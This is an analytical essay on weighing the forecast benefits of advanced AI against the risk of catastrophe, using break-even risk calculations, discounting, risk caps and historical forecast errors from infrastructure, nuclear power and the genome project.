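# Estimating the benefits of advanced AI when deciding whether to accept catastrophic risk

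## How an expected benefit can justify a risk of catastrophe

Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) may bring faster economic growth, faster scientific progress and longer, healthier lives. Many AI researchers also think it could cause a catastrophe, possibly human extinction. A company or government that goes ahead with it accepts some risk of catastrophe in order to gain the benefits. The case for accepting that risk depends on how large the benefits would be, how soon they would come and how likely they are. Governments have faced the same kind of choice over nuclear power, laboratory work on dangerous viruses and climate policy. Economists and philosophers analyze all of these choices with similar tools, most of which rest on expected value.

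The expected value of a choice is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A ticket with a 1% chance of winning $1,000 has an expected value of $10. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Gowers (2026) calculates in the same way that if mathematicians could lower the probability of extinction by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million.

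Catastrophic risk is the probability of harm on the scale of many millions of deaths or worse. Existential risk is the extreme kind, the probability of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) defines the terms in nearly the same way, and counts an event as a catastrophe if it causes several million deaths or severely disrupts the global order.

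Estimating a benefit also requires a baseline, which is what would happen without the technology, or with a later and safer version of it. Only the gain over that baseline can count in favour of taking a risk, since people would have had the rest anyway.

### Break-even risk

Let V₀ be the value of life without the technology and V₁ its value if the technology arrives and succeeds, and count a catastrophe as zero. Refusing gives V₀ for certain. Accepting gives V₁ with probability 1 − p and nothing with probability p, so its expected value is (1 − p) × V₁. Accepting therefore raises expected value when (1 − p) × V₁ is greater than V₀, which rearranges to

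p < 1 − V₀/V₁

The right-hand side is the break-even risk, the probability of catastrophe at which accepting and refusing have equal expected value.

Suppose first that the technology would make life 10% better. Then V₀/V₁ is 1/1.1 and the break-even risk is about 9%. If the true gain is only 5%, the break-even risk drops to about 5%. An error in the estimated benefit therefore causes a nearly proportional error in the risk that a decision-maker should accept.

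In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Bostrom (2026) supposes that AI far beyond human ability could lengthen remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 1,400, a 35-fold gain. The break-even risk is then 1 − 1/35, or about 97%. If the gain were only 17.5-fold, the break-even risk would still be about 94%. Halving the gain doubles the chance of survival that the gamble requires, from about 3% to 6%, but few people who argue about AI risk would change their minds over that difference.

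A large gain may also not happen. If the 35-fold gain has only a 10% chance of happening, and life otherwise goes on unchanged, then success is worth on average 0.1 × 35 + 0.9 × 1, or 4.4 times ordinary life, and the break-even risk is 77%. The break-even risk falls to the 9% of the first case only if the chance of the gain falls to about 0.3%. Errors in estimating the benefit therefore matter most when the benefit is modest. When it is enormous, a forecaster can be wrong by a factor of ten and still recommend a gamble that most people would find appalling, which is a reason to examine closely how the estimate was made.

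Rearranging the formula gives the gain needed to justify a known risk p, which is p/(1 − p). *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) cites a 2023 survey in which 1,321 AI researchers estimated the probability that AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent disempowerment of humanity. Their median answer was 5% and their mean 16.2%. To break even, AI would have to improve life by a little over 5% at the median risk and about 19% at the mean. According to *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026), Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, estimated in September 2026 that the chance of extinction within a decade was above 10%, which would require a gain of more than 11%. If the realistic benefit is between 5% and 20%, whether it justifies the risk can depend on both the forecast and the choice of expert.

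Assigning catastrophe a value of zero suits extinction but not every disaster. If a catastrophe would leave some value Vc, the break-even risk becomes (V₁ − V₀)/(V₁ − Vc). For a 10% gain, the break-even risk is 9% if the catastrophe has zero value, about 17% if it destroys half the value of life, and about 5% if it is as bad as ordinary life is good. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) uses a different low reference point. It compares an AI agent's results with a baseline, the value people would have if nobody deployed the agent, and with the typically far lower value of a course of events unrelated to human preferences. A catastrophe in this sense undoes benefits that past human activity secured.

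### A later, safer version

Most people who want to slow AI down do not propose to give up its benefits for good. Daniel Kokotajlo, who heads the research group AI Futures Project, advocates a temporary pause by the United States and China. He told Semafor in 2026 that his group were "not exactly de-growthers" and that enjoying the growth meant avoiding the risks. If such a pause is possible, the benefits of having the technology now should be compared with the benefits of having it later.

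The highest acceptable risk falls sharply when launching now is compared with launching later instead of never launching. Take the 35-fold gain again and suppose, for illustration, that a delay would cut the risk of catastrophe to 5% but lose a tenth of the total value, because people die or go without in the meantime. Launching later is then worth 0.95 × 0.9 × 35, and launching now is worth (1 − p) × 35, where p is the risk of catastrophe from launching now. Launching now is better only if p is below 1 − 0.95 × 0.9, or 14.5%, whereas the limit was 97% when the alternative was never launching. The 35 cancels because both choices offer the same gain, so the decision depends on how much value the delay loses and how much it reduces the risk.

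Delaying advanced AI has its own dangers. Bostrom, who thinks even high risks are often worth accepting, points out that about 170,000 people die every day and that other existential risks continue during a delay. He too treats the question as one of when to launch, noting that a later launch may be safer.

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, gives rough estimates of how much delaying AI development for safety research reduces the risk of catastrophe and how much benefit is lost. In one scenario of this economic model, an AI laboratory devotes all its computing power to safety research before following the development path it would otherwise have taken. The probability of catastrophe is 8%, against 75% at full speed, and customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services. Gan does not combine the two results, but a crude calculation that treats those five years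 of services as all that is at stake implies that full speed would be the better choice only if its risk of catastrophe were below about 20% (1 − 0.92 × 0.87). The 75% is only a judgement, taken from a worked example in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026). The result also depends on the productivity of safety research, which nobody has measured, and if extra time produces little protection, waiting mostly delays the benefits.

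Delay can bring knowledge as well as protection. The value of keeping a choice open until one knows more is called option value. Suppose a technology would make life 20% better but has a 10% chance of being the kind that ends in catastrophe. Accepting it at once is worth 0.9 × 1.2, or 1.08 times ordinary life, which is better than refusing it for ever. If a year's delay would reveal which kind it is but lose 1% of all value, waiting is worth 0.99 × (0.9 × 1.2 + 0.1 × 1), or about 1.17, because people can still refuse the technology in the bad case. Waiting has this advantage because a society can adopt a technology late but cannot undo an extinction. If people learn nothing during the year, the advantage disappears. How long to wait therefore depends on how fast people learn, which the economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman have modelled for gradual adoption.

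### Measuring the benefit

So far V₀ and V₁ have been abstract numbers. Forecasters usually express AI's benefits as income or years of life, and neither converts simply into value.

Each additional unit of consumption adds less to a person's wellbeing the more they already have, which economists call diminishing marginal utility. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, uses a curve on which doubling someone's consumption cuts the value of a further dollar to a quarter. On that curve, if the first doubling adds half a unit of wellbeing, the second adds only a quarter, although it brings twice as many dollars. If incomes are forecast to quadruple but only double, the forecast gives three times the actual extra money and one and a half times the actual extra wellbeing. The steeper the curve, the less risk a growth forecast can justify, and the results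 of Jones's other model, which weighs growth against extinction risk, depend largely on this steepness.

Governments weigh income against deaths using the value of a statistical life, which is the money people give up for small reductions in their risk of death, scaled up to one death avoided. If 10,000 people each pay $1,000 to escape a 1-in-10,000 risk, they pay $10 million in total and avoid one death on average. According to Jones, American agencies routinely use about that figure. *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), from Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, used about £1 million and warned that this was not the value society or a court might put on a real person's life. At $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year of American output per head. The method is less reliable for large risks. It would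 value avoiding a 50% risk at $5 million per person, which hardly anyone could pay.

A growth forecast can easily make too much risk seem acceptable. Jones calculates that the same $10 million is about 180 times an average American's yearly consumption. For someone with 40 years to live, a 10% rise in consumption adds at most 4 years' consumption to a life worth 180. The value of life therefore rises by about 2%, and the break-even risk is also about 2%. Someone who put the 10% straight into the formula would accept a risk of 9%.

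The value of a benefit also depends on when it comes. The discount rate is the yearly rate at which future benefits and harms lose weight in the calculation. One part reflects the expectation that people will be richer later and need the money less. The other part, pure time preference, gives later wellbeing less weight only because it is later. Bostrom tries a pure rate of 3% a year, while Jones's yearly factor of 0.99 amounts to about 1%. A benefit 50 years away keeps 23% of its weight at 3% and 61% at 1%. Climate economists have disagreed for years about the choice between such rates. Discounting weakens the case for a risky technology most when the danger comes early and the benefit late. At a 3% rate, a lasting improvement worth 10% if it began today is worth less than 5% if it begins in 25 years. If the catastrophe would strike at the outset, that delay lowers the break-even risk from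 9% to under 5%.

### Whose lives count

On the person-affecting view, a decision should depend on its effects on people who exist now or will exist whatever anyone decides. Extinction is then terrible because it kills those people, and the absence of later generations doesn't make it worse.

On the impersonal view, future people's lives also count, including the lives of those who will exist only if humanity survives. The loss from extinction therefore includes everything those generations would have had.

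Whether future generations count can matter more than any error in the forecast. Suppose that people now alive make up a thousandth of all the value at stake, and that a technology would make their lives 35 times better while leaving later generations as they would have been. Total value rises from 1,000 to 1,034, so the break-even risk is about 3%, compared with 97% if only people now alive count. The break-even risk is higher if the technology would also improve later lives or protect humanity from other dangers. The philosopher David Thorstad questions whether the future deserves so much weight. According to a summary of his *High risk, low reward*, the case for reducing existential risk is weaker when the risk is higher. If humanity faces severe danger century after century, it will probably not last long anyway, so escaping one catastrophe preserves less.

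### Who bears the risk, and whether any benefit is enough

Expected value adds up gains and losses regardless of who gets them. A technology that made half the world 30% better off and the other half 10% worse off would produce an average gain of 10%. Under the formula, that gain would justify exposing everyone to a 9% risk of death, including the half made worse off. Decision-makers also differ in what they stand to gain. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models rival states, each with its own threshold of catastrophic risk above which a pause is its best response, so two governments that agree on the size of the risk could still disagree on whether to pause.

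Accepting a risk of catastrophe also raises the question of consent. In an interview reported in *Big Tech execs playing 'Russian roulette' in the AI arms race* (Bove, 2026), the computer scientist Stuart Russell accused governments of letting companies "play Russian roulette with every human being on earth". Bostrom rejects the comparison and likens humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who must decide on a dangerous operation. His analogy accounts for the risk of doing nothing, but the patient agrees to the surgery, while most of the people whom AI might kill have no say in its development. In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), which drew on 166 experts, participants generally agreed that neither AI companies nor governments should set the limits alone.

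Some people would go further and cap certain risks whatever the benefit. HSE reasons that a rule that only compares costs with benefits sets no upper limit on risk, so a big enough benefit can justify anything (the 97% above is an example). Its alternative starts from the premise that everyone has an unconditional right to some level of protection, and that risks beyond that level are "unacceptable whatever the benefits". HSE also believes that society rejects some hazards because their consequences are too extreme, however unlikely they are. In practice, it combines the two approaches by capping risk and weighing costs against benefits below the cap. Its suggested caps are a yearly risk of death of 1 in 1,000 for workers and 1 in 10,000 for members of the public who have a risk imposed on them.

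Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, add a practical argument for setting risk limits in advance. A company that has already built a system has a strong incentive to find its risk acceptable, and a limit fixed beforehand makes that harder to do. The argument is stronger when the people forecasting the benefit hope to profit from it.

Fixed limits have drawbacks too. HSE concedes that they can push regulators towards worst-case assumptions and require disproportionate spending on safety. It treats its own figures as guidelines and allows exceptions. Koessler and colleagues think estimates of AI risk are still too unreliable for a strict rule, and warn that such a rule would tempt companies to produce low estimates. They would also allow a looser limit when the benefits are greater, which partly defeats the purpose of an absolute cap. Regulators disagree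 about where to set limits: for accidents that kill 1,000 people, Koessler and colleagues found acceptable frequencies ranging from one in a million to one in a hundred billion per year.

Extinction would kill everyone, so a yearly risk of extinction is also each person's yearly risk of death. HSE's ceiling for the public would therefore cap it at 0.01% a year, before any allowance for the number of people who would die together. The AI Futures Project suggests, as an example, that regulators hold each leading AI company below a 1% existential risk per month. Three companies at that limit would create a combined risk of about 30% in a year. The project calls this threshold "enormously high" compared with the American aviation standard of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight-hours. It chose the number by asking how far the United States could reduce the risk while staying ahead of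 China.

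## Promised and delivered benefits in public works and nuclear power

Public works provide the best statistical evidence on whether promised benefits arrive, because governments have approved thousands of roads, railways and dams based on written forecasts. Flyvbjerg and Bester (2021), in *The Cost-Benefit Fallacy*, assembled 2,062 projects of eight types from 104 countries, with data from 1927 to 2013. They compared each project's actual costs or benefits with the estimates made when the project was approved. They measured benefits by use in the first year of operation, such as the number of passengers on a new railway, because records for later years are rare. Even so, only 786 projects had usable figures on benefits, and only 327 had figures on both benefits and costs.

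| Type | Projects with benefit data | Average benefit shortfall | Average cost overrun | Implied overestimate of benefit-cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bus rapid transit | 4 | 58% | 41% | 236% |
| Rail | 74 | 34% | 40% | 112% |
| Tunnels | 23 | 19% | 36% | 68% |
| Dams | 84 | 11% | 96% | 120% |
| Power plants | 23 | 6% | 36% | 45% |
| Bridges | 26 | 4% | 32% | 38% |
| Roads | 532 | 4% | 24% | 29% |
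| Buildings | 20 | 1% | 36% | 37% |

The benefit-cost ratio is a project's benefits divided by its costs. Flyvbjerg and Bester conclude that forecasters typically overestimated it by about 50% to 200%, depending on the type of project. Their averages imply the somewhat wider range shown in the last column.

Costs account for most of the error except in rail and bus rapid transit. Across all project types, benefits fell short by only 6% on average, and for bridges, buildings and power plants the shortfall could have arisen by chance. For a technology that forecasters expect to make life 10% better, a 6% shortfall would lower the break-even risk only from 9.1% to 8.6%. A shortfall as large as rail's would lower it to 6.2%, and one as large as bus rapid transit's would lower it to 4%.

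Early shortfalls tend to last. More than five years after the Channel Tunnel opened, it carried 45% of the train passengers forecast for its first year, and traffic had still not caught up after 20 years. Some projects do better. The benefits of Denmark's Great Belt bridge beat the forecast by 90% and outweighed a 45% cost overrun. But in about 80% of projects, extra benefits did not make up for extra costs. Flyvbjerg and Bester found no sign that forecasters had improved over the decades.

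These figures measure how wrong the forecasts were, not whether the projects were worth building. First-year demand leaves out later traffic growth, and the data also omit operating costs and effects on people who never use the project. Whether a project was worth building also depends on how large a return was forecast. With the average errors in the sample, a project forecast to return $2 for every $1 spent would return about $1.35, and the government would still have been right to build it, but a project forecast to return $1.20 would return about 81 cents and should not have been built. Flyvbjerg and Bester's verdict that cost-benefit analysis is "worse than worthless" therefore goes further than their data support.

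A better test compares the forecast return on a whole project with the return it achieved. *Optimism Bias in Multilateral Development Banks' Infrastructure Appraisals* (Parra López, 2026) does this for 574 transport projects financed by three development banks. World Bank road projects were forecast to return 35.6% a year to society and returned 37.6%. Its railways, ports and airports were forecast to return 29.9% and returned 29.0%. With each project counted once, none of the banks' average returns differed significantly from the forecast. The banks calculate achieved returns about a year after construction ends, so the later years of benefit are still estimates. Their projects also rarely include anything as complex as high-speed rail. National records look worse. Parra López cites a French review in which 10 of 13 projects returned less than forecast and five lost money for society.

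### Why forecast benefits are too high

Optimism is the most familiar explanation. Planners honestly expect their own project to go well and give too little weight to the problems that earlier projects commonly had. Flyvbjerg and Bester describe the head of a large public infrastructure provider who blamed the cost overrun of a high-speed rail line on slow construction, difficult geology and rising prices. Because all three are common in large projects, Flyvbjerg and Bester asked why the forecast had not allowed for them.

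Strategic exaggeration occurs when a sponsor deliberately inflates the benefits or hides the costs to win approval. Flyvbjerg and Bester cite executives at the V.C. Summer nuclear plant in South Carolina, who pleaded guilty to fraud after misleading investors about its costs and completion date. Parra López suspects that such exaggeration explains more of the usual bias than optimism does. Development banks have less reason to exaggerate, because the borrowing government proposes and builds the project while the bank appraises it and must later publish a review. His data do not fully support the inference, because the banks' economists still underestimated costs and delays (by 21 months on average for roads). Their forecasts of returns came out right partly because they also underestimated traffic.

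Benefits can also fall short because of the optimizer's curse, which requires neither optimism nor dishonesty. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The optimizer's curse*, proved that people who choose the option with the highest estimated value should expect it to deliver less than the estimate, even when every estimate is right on average. This happens because the option that looks best is likely to be one whose value they overestimated.

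Suppose a government can back one of three technologies, each of which would make life 10% better. Its analysts are honest but imprecise, and each estimate is equally likely to be 5% or 15%. The chance that all three estimates are low is one in eight, so the highest is 15% seven times out of eight and averages 13.75% overall. If the government picks the technology with the highest estimate, it will on average expect a benefit more than a third too large, and it will accept a risk of about 12% when the true break-even risk is 9%.

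The curse grows with the number of options and shrinks as their true values move further apart. Smith and Winkler (2007), correcting an error in their original simulation, calculated that with three equally good options the average disappointment is 0.85 standard deviations (a standard deviation is roughly the typical size of an error in the estimates). When the options' true values lie two standard deviations apart, the disappointment falls to 0.21, because the option that looks best usually is the best. With 30 equally good options, it is about two standard deviations, according to *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*.

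Eliasson and Fosgerau (2013), in *Cost overruns and demand shortfalls*, tested whether selecting the projects that look best could explain the recorded benefit shortfalls in public works. They took 461 road and rail proposals that had competed for a place in Sweden's transport plan, treated the listed costs and benefits as true, added random errors that favoured no project, and selected the 100 proposals that then looked best. The benefit estimates for the selected projects were about 15% too high when the typical error was 30%, and about 30% too high when it was 50%. Estimates 30% too high mean a shortfall of about 23%, which is larger than the average for every type of project in Flyvbjerg and Bester's data except rail and bus rapid transit. Selection alone could therefore account for much of the recorded shortfall, although this does not prove that planners were honest.

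Demanding a higher forecast benefit before approving a project makes this bias larger, since a project then needs a larger error in its favor to pass. Choosing projects by estimated value is still worthwhile, because in the Swedish simulations it did far better than choosing at random, even when the estimates were poor.

### Correcting a forecast

The standard remedy for the optimizer's curse is to move each estimate towards the average for similar options, moving the least certain estimates most. If similar technologies have brought gains averaging 10%, and those gains varied about as much as the estimates err, an estimate of 15% should come down to 12.5%. This remedy is hard to apply to something new because it is unclear which average to use.

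Predicted benefits need correcting even with better data. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, studied rules that a computer learns from past data, such as rules for where to settle refugees. They showed that large, spurious benefits can appear even when analysts' usual defences all hold: the model is accurate and has the right form, the data come from random assignment, and the model was tested on held-back data.

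In reference class forecasting, a planner collects the ratio of actual to forecast results for a class of similar finished projects and uses the spread of those ratios to adjust a new forecast. A forecast of 10 million railway passengers a year would be cut to 6.6 million using Flyvbjerg and Bester's average ratio, and a cautious planner could use a ratio from the worse half of the class. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman called this way of thinking the outside view because it sets aside the details of the project. Britain and Denmark have made the method mandatory for some public investments.

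Eliasson and Fosgerau point out that applying the same correction to every project's benefit forecast leaves the projects' ranking unchanged, so it cannot help a government choose among them. This matters less when a government is weighing one technology against the risk of catastrophe, because a lower estimated benefit then lowers the acceptable risk. A more serious weakness is that sponsors who expect a discount can inflate their forecasts further. Flyvbjerg and Bester therefore also want independent audits and penalties for forecasters whose forecasts are badly wrong.

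### Nuclear power

Nuclear power carries a small risk of a disaster that would harm many people besides its customers. In a 1957 study, WASH-740, the US Atomic Energy Commission estimated that a severe reactor accident could kill 3,400 people and injure 43,000. Those figures are far below the millions of deaths that people fear from AI, but officials likewise accepted a danger for the sake of benefits that did not yet exist. Also in 1957, Congress capped liability for an accident at $560 million, which left the public exposed to any larger loss.

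The most famous forecast of those benefits came from the AEC's chairman, Lewis Strauss, who told science writers in 1954 that their children would enjoy electricity "too cheap to meter". His speech dealt with fission, which powers every commercial reactor. Defenders of the industry later argued that he meant fusion but could not mention it because the programme was secret. Thomas Wellock, the historian who wrote the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Too Cheap to Meter*, found nothing in Strauss's papers to support this. When reporters asked Strauss about commercial reactors a few days after the speech, he repeated the prediction and said that the day might be "close at hand". In 1955 he described fusion as a very distant prospect.

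Strauss had presented the prediction as his own and not the AEC's, and the electricity industry disowned it. The president of one utility called it "a myth" because fuel made up so little of a customer's bill. Even if fuel were free, customers would have to pay for the power station and the wires. The Atlantic Council (2018), a think tank, credits Strauss with also foreseeing fewer famines, faster travel and better health in the same speech.

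The AEC's official forecasts of nuclear capacity are a fairer test, and they erred in both directions. In 1962 the AEC projected that the United States would have 40 gigawatts by 1980, and it had about 52. In 1972, during a boom in which utilities were ordering about 23 reactors a year, the AEC forecast between 825 and 1,500 gigawatts by 2000. Actual capacity in 2000 was about 98 gigawatts, about an eighth of the low end of the forecast and a fifteenth of the high end.

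Other forecasts from the 1970s were also too high. *Power Produced by Nuclear Fission Reactors* (1974) reported an estimate that nuclear energy would supply at least as much power as fossil fuels by 2000. That year, fossil fuels supplied about 70% of American electricity and nuclear power about 20%. In 1979 GAO, the auditing office of the US Congress, still had a scenario in which nuclear capacity reached 340 gigawatts by 2000. For this scenario, GAO assumed that the recent accident at Three Mile Island would not slow the industry's long-term growth.

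Part of the error came from overestimating demand. Energy models of the early 1970s extrapolated from years of cheap oil and did not include the efficiency gains that followed the oil shocks. According to Global Chance, a French group critical of nuclear power, official planners in 1973 expected France to use 750 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2000, but it used 430. The state utility had kept all its reactor orders, which Global Chance blames for lasting overcapacity.

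Building fewer reactors than forecast does less harm than building a railway that carries fewer passengers than forecast. An unbuilt reactor produces no electricity, but it also costs little and cannot melt down, so the shortfall in nuclear capacity removed most of the risk.

### How accepted risk rises with benefit

A government with a reliable forecast of benefits still has to decide how much risk they justify. Chauncey Starr, an engineer who had led the reactor builder Atomics International, tried to work this out from the risks Americans already tolerated. In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), he compared the death rates of activities such as driving, flying and hunting with their benefits, measured by what people spent on or earned from each activity. He concluded that accepted risk rises roughly with the cube of the benefit. He also estimated that people accept about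 1,000 times more risk in activities they choose than in activities imposed on them.

Forecasting errors are much more dangerous under a cube law, where doubling the benefit justifies eight times the risk. A society that relied on forecasts as inflated as those for rail would then accept about 3.5 times as much risk as it should. Under the break-even formula, the acceptable risk rises only roughly in proportion to the benefit when gains are small.

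The evidence for the cube law is weak. Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, reworked Starr's data and found the results very sensitive to his assumptions. Fischhoff, Slovic and colleagues (1978), in *How Safe Is Safe Enough?*, asked 76 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic group, to rate 30 activities and technologies. The ratings showed little relation between perceived benefits and existing risks, many of which the respondents thought too high. The respondents would accept somewhat more risk where the benefit was greater, so Starr may have been right that acceptable risk rises with benefit. But people are exposed to some risks because they do not know about them or cannot avoid them, so a historical death rate cannot show that anyone agreed to the risk.

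### Benefits that forecasters missed

Nuclear power brought a large benefit, though not the nearly free electricity that Strauss promised. In *Prevented Mortality and Greenhouse Gas Emissions from Historical and Projected Nuclear Power*, Kharecha and Hansen (2013) estimated that it prevented about 1.84 million deaths from air pollution between 1971 and 2009 by replacing fossil fuels. They attributed about 4,900 deaths to nuclear power itself. On these figures, a government that refused nuclear power because it disbelieved Strauss's promise would have caused more deaths than it prevented. Cancelling reactors also led to deaths wherever coal plants took their place.

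The estimate depends heavily on what would have happened without nuclear power. Kharecha and Hansen assume that fossil fuels would have generated the same electricity. The number of deaths avoided would be smaller if, without reactors, countries had used less power or built more dams. Kharecha and Hansen also project that nuclear power could prevent another 420,000 deaths by 2050 if it replaces gas, and about 7 million if it replaces coal.

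Official forecasters repeatedly underestimated the growth of solar power. In 2009, when the world had about 23 gigawatts of solar capacity, the International Energy Agency projected 244 gigawatts by 2030. The world passed that level in 2016 and had more than five times as much by the end of 2023. The agency's main projection assumed that governments would keep their existing policies, so it was not strictly a prediction, but the agency also underestimated how far prices would fall. Manufacturers make solar panels by the million and learn to make them more cheaply, whereas a nuclear plant is a huge construction project that takes years to finish.

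The costs of safety rules have often been lower than forecast. Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson (2000), in *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates*, compared forecasts with results for 28 regulations, most of them American environmental and workplace rules. The forecast of total cost was too high for 14 rules and too low for only three. One reason was that companies found cheaper ways to comply than expected. Another was that some rules achieved less than planned, because companies did not fully comply or regulators had misjudged the baseline. Those rules probably delivered smaller benefits too, so a lower total cost does not always mean that protection was cheaper than expected.

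### How much of this applies to AI

Reference class forecasting is hard to apply to advanced AI because it requires forecasts and results from many completed projects of the same kind, and only a few technologies have been as general as electricity or the computer. Medical forecasts and earlier forecasts of AI's effect on growth are closer comparisons than railways, but they too concern technologies less powerful than advanced AI.

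Errors as large as those in public works would barely change the case for accepting risk in exchange for a very large gain. A 58% shortfall in benefits, the worst average in Flyvbjerg and Bester's data, would lower the break-even risk for Bostrom's 35-fold gain in life expectancy from 97% to 93%. An error like the AEC's in 1972 would lower it to between 69% and 80%.

The optimizer's curse applies more directly, since it arises from how people choose, whatever they are building. Suppose several companies each estimate whether launching a powerful AI system is worth the risk, and any of them can launch alone. The first to launch will probably be one that has overestimated the benefit or underestimated the risk, even if the companies' estimates are right on average. The more companies there are, the larger the likely error. Each company should therefore require a wider margin of benefit over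 risk than its own calculation suggests.

AI companies also have a motive for strategic exaggeration, because they sell the technology whose benefits they forecast. Separating the appraiser from the sponsor and reviewing the results, as development banks do, would help. This would work best if companies released gradually stronger systems, because each review could then inform the next decision, but it could not correct a single launch that ended in extinction.

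Some of AI's benefits may follow the pattern of solar power, and others that of nuclear power. Copying software is even cheaper than making solar panels, so forecasters could easily underestimate how fast people will adopt it. Benefits that require new power stations, clinical trials or changes in the law will probably arrive more slowly. Building fewer reactors reduced the danger from nuclear power, but one sufficiently capable AI system could cause a catastrophe before most of the promised benefits had arrived.

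Forecasts of the losses from caution need the same scrutiny. If companies warn that safety rules will delay great benefits, the findings of Harrington and colleagues are a reason to suspect exaggeration. However, their evidence comes from rules on particular hazards, and pausing a whole technology could do much more harm, as the deaths from coal smoke show.

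## Scientific and medical benefits, from the genome project to AI drug discovery

Bostrom's 35-fold gain in life expectancy would have to come largely from medicine, because people could live that long only if doctors learned to prevent or repair ageing. Some of the best documented medical forecasts concern the Human Genome Project, the international effort from 1990 to 2003 to read the whole of human DNA.

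### From a finding to a longer life

A new medicine usually starts with a finding about the cause of a disease, for example that a certain protein is overactive in patients. Researchers then look for a molecule that blocks the protein, and test it on cells and animals. According to *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery*, this stage typically takes four to five years. A molecule that survives it becomes a drug candidate and goes through three phases of trials in people. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* gives these figures from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the American drug regulator:

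| Phase | People | Main question | Length | Share that move on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 20 to 100 | Is it safe, and at what dose? | Several months | About 70% |
| II | Up to several hundred | Does it seem to work? | Several months to 2 years | About 33% |
| III | 300 to 3,000 | Does it beat the alternative? | 1 to 4 years | 25% to 30% |

On these figures, only 6% or 7% of candidates get through all three phases. *Costs of Drug Development and Research and Development Intensity in the US* puts the overall chance of success slightly higher, at 8.5%, ranging from 4.1% for cancer drugs to 17.8% for blood disorder drugs. The average direct cost of developing a drug is about $173 million, or $516 million including failed candidates.

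The trials also take longer than the table suggests, since companies need time between phases to analyze results, raise money and recruit patients. For cancer drugs, *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* cites an average of 10.8 years for the three phases. The whole process takes 10 to 15 years, according to *Integration of microphysiological systems with computational and digital twin modeling*.

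Even after a drug is approved, doctors have to prescribe it and somebody has to pay for it. Bristol Myers Squibb launched the psoriasis pill Sotyktu in 2022 and expected a blockbuster. Worldwide sales in 2025 were only $291 million, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026).

The number of new drugs approved per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research has fallen about 80-fold over six decades, halving roughly every nine years, even though chemistry, computing and genetics all improved enormously. Anyone who forecasts that a better research tool will make medical progress much faster is therefore forecasting a break with a long trend.

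### What the genome project promised

On 26 June 2000, President Clinton announced the completion of the first survey of the human genome and predicted that genome science would "revolutionize the diagnosis, prevention, and treatment of most, if not all, human diseases". The White House's *President Clinton Announces the Completion of the First Survey* (2000) referred to a new era of molecular medicine. Clinton gave no dates, and Francis Collins, who had led the American part of the project, thought this wise in *Has the revolution arrived?* (2010). But an undated prediction is of little use in weighing a risk, because nobody can discount the benefits for delay or work out who will live to receive them.

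In a 1999 lecture, Collins set his predictions in 2010, imagining a visit to the doctor by John, a 23-year-old smoker with high cholesterol. John takes 15 genetic tests and learns that he has a 70% lifetime risk of heart disease and a 40% risk of lung cancer. Drugs chosen to suit his genes bring his cholesterol down to normal, and his lung cancer risk persuades him to quit smoking. Twenty years after the lecture, Joyner and Paneth (2019) concluded in *Precision medicine's rosy predictions haven't come true* that the lecture's predictions had failed.

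Collins judged more favourably six predictions for 2010 that he had made in 2000, saying that all had come true "with some caveats". He had predicted genetic tests for a dozen conditions, ways to reduce the risk for several of them, family doctors who practised genetic medicine, widespread testing of embryos, an American ban on genetic discrimination, and unequal access to all this. Yet in the same article he conceded that the project had "not yet directly affected the health care of most individuals". Both can be true because his predictions were mostly about tests and laws, and none was about how much healthier people would be. Forecasts of AI's benefits that count discoveries or drug candidates can likewise come true without people becoming healthier.

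By 2010, doctors could use genetic tests to tell which breast cancer patients needed chemotherapy and predict how patients would respond to more than a dozen drugs. Collins also pointed to targeted cancer drugs such as trastuzumab and imatinib. But the FDA had approved trastuzumab in 1998. Imatinib was already producing dramatic results in early trials shortly after the 2000 announcement, when *Implications of the Genome Project for Medical Science*, by Collins, McKusick and Jegalian, described it under its laboratory name. Patients would probably have had both drugs without the completed genome, so neither adds much to the gain over the baseline.

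Collins's predictions extended to 2040. Some of those in the table below come from his slides in *Perspectives on the Human Genome Project* (Collins, 2010), and others come from a review that the biotechnology magazine GEN published 20 years after the first drafts of the genome.

| Prediction | Due | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Genetic tests for a dozen conditions | 2010 | On time |
| American law against genetic discrimination | 2010 | Early, in 2008 |
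| Successful gene therapy for a few conditions | 2010 | Late, with American approvals in 2017 and 2019 |
| Cancer treatment matched to each tumour's molecular faults | 2020 | Partly met, and routine for some cancers |
| Genetic testing as standard practice for many drugs | 2020 | Mostly missed |
| Gene-based designer drugs for diabetes and high blood pressure | 2020 | Mostly missed |
| A complete personal genome for under $1,000 | 2030 | Early, in 2014 |
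| Average life span of 90 | 2030 | Almost certain to fail |

Collins was right that gene therapies would work, but they arrived later than he predicted. By 2000 the field had already suffered a series of disappointments, and researchers still needed safer ways to carry genes into the body. The FDA approved Luxturna, for a rare inherited blindness, in 2017 and Zolgensma, for spinal muscular atrophy, in 2019, seven and nine years after Collins's date. In 2023 it approved Casgevy, which treats sickle-cell disease by editing patients' blood-forming cells.

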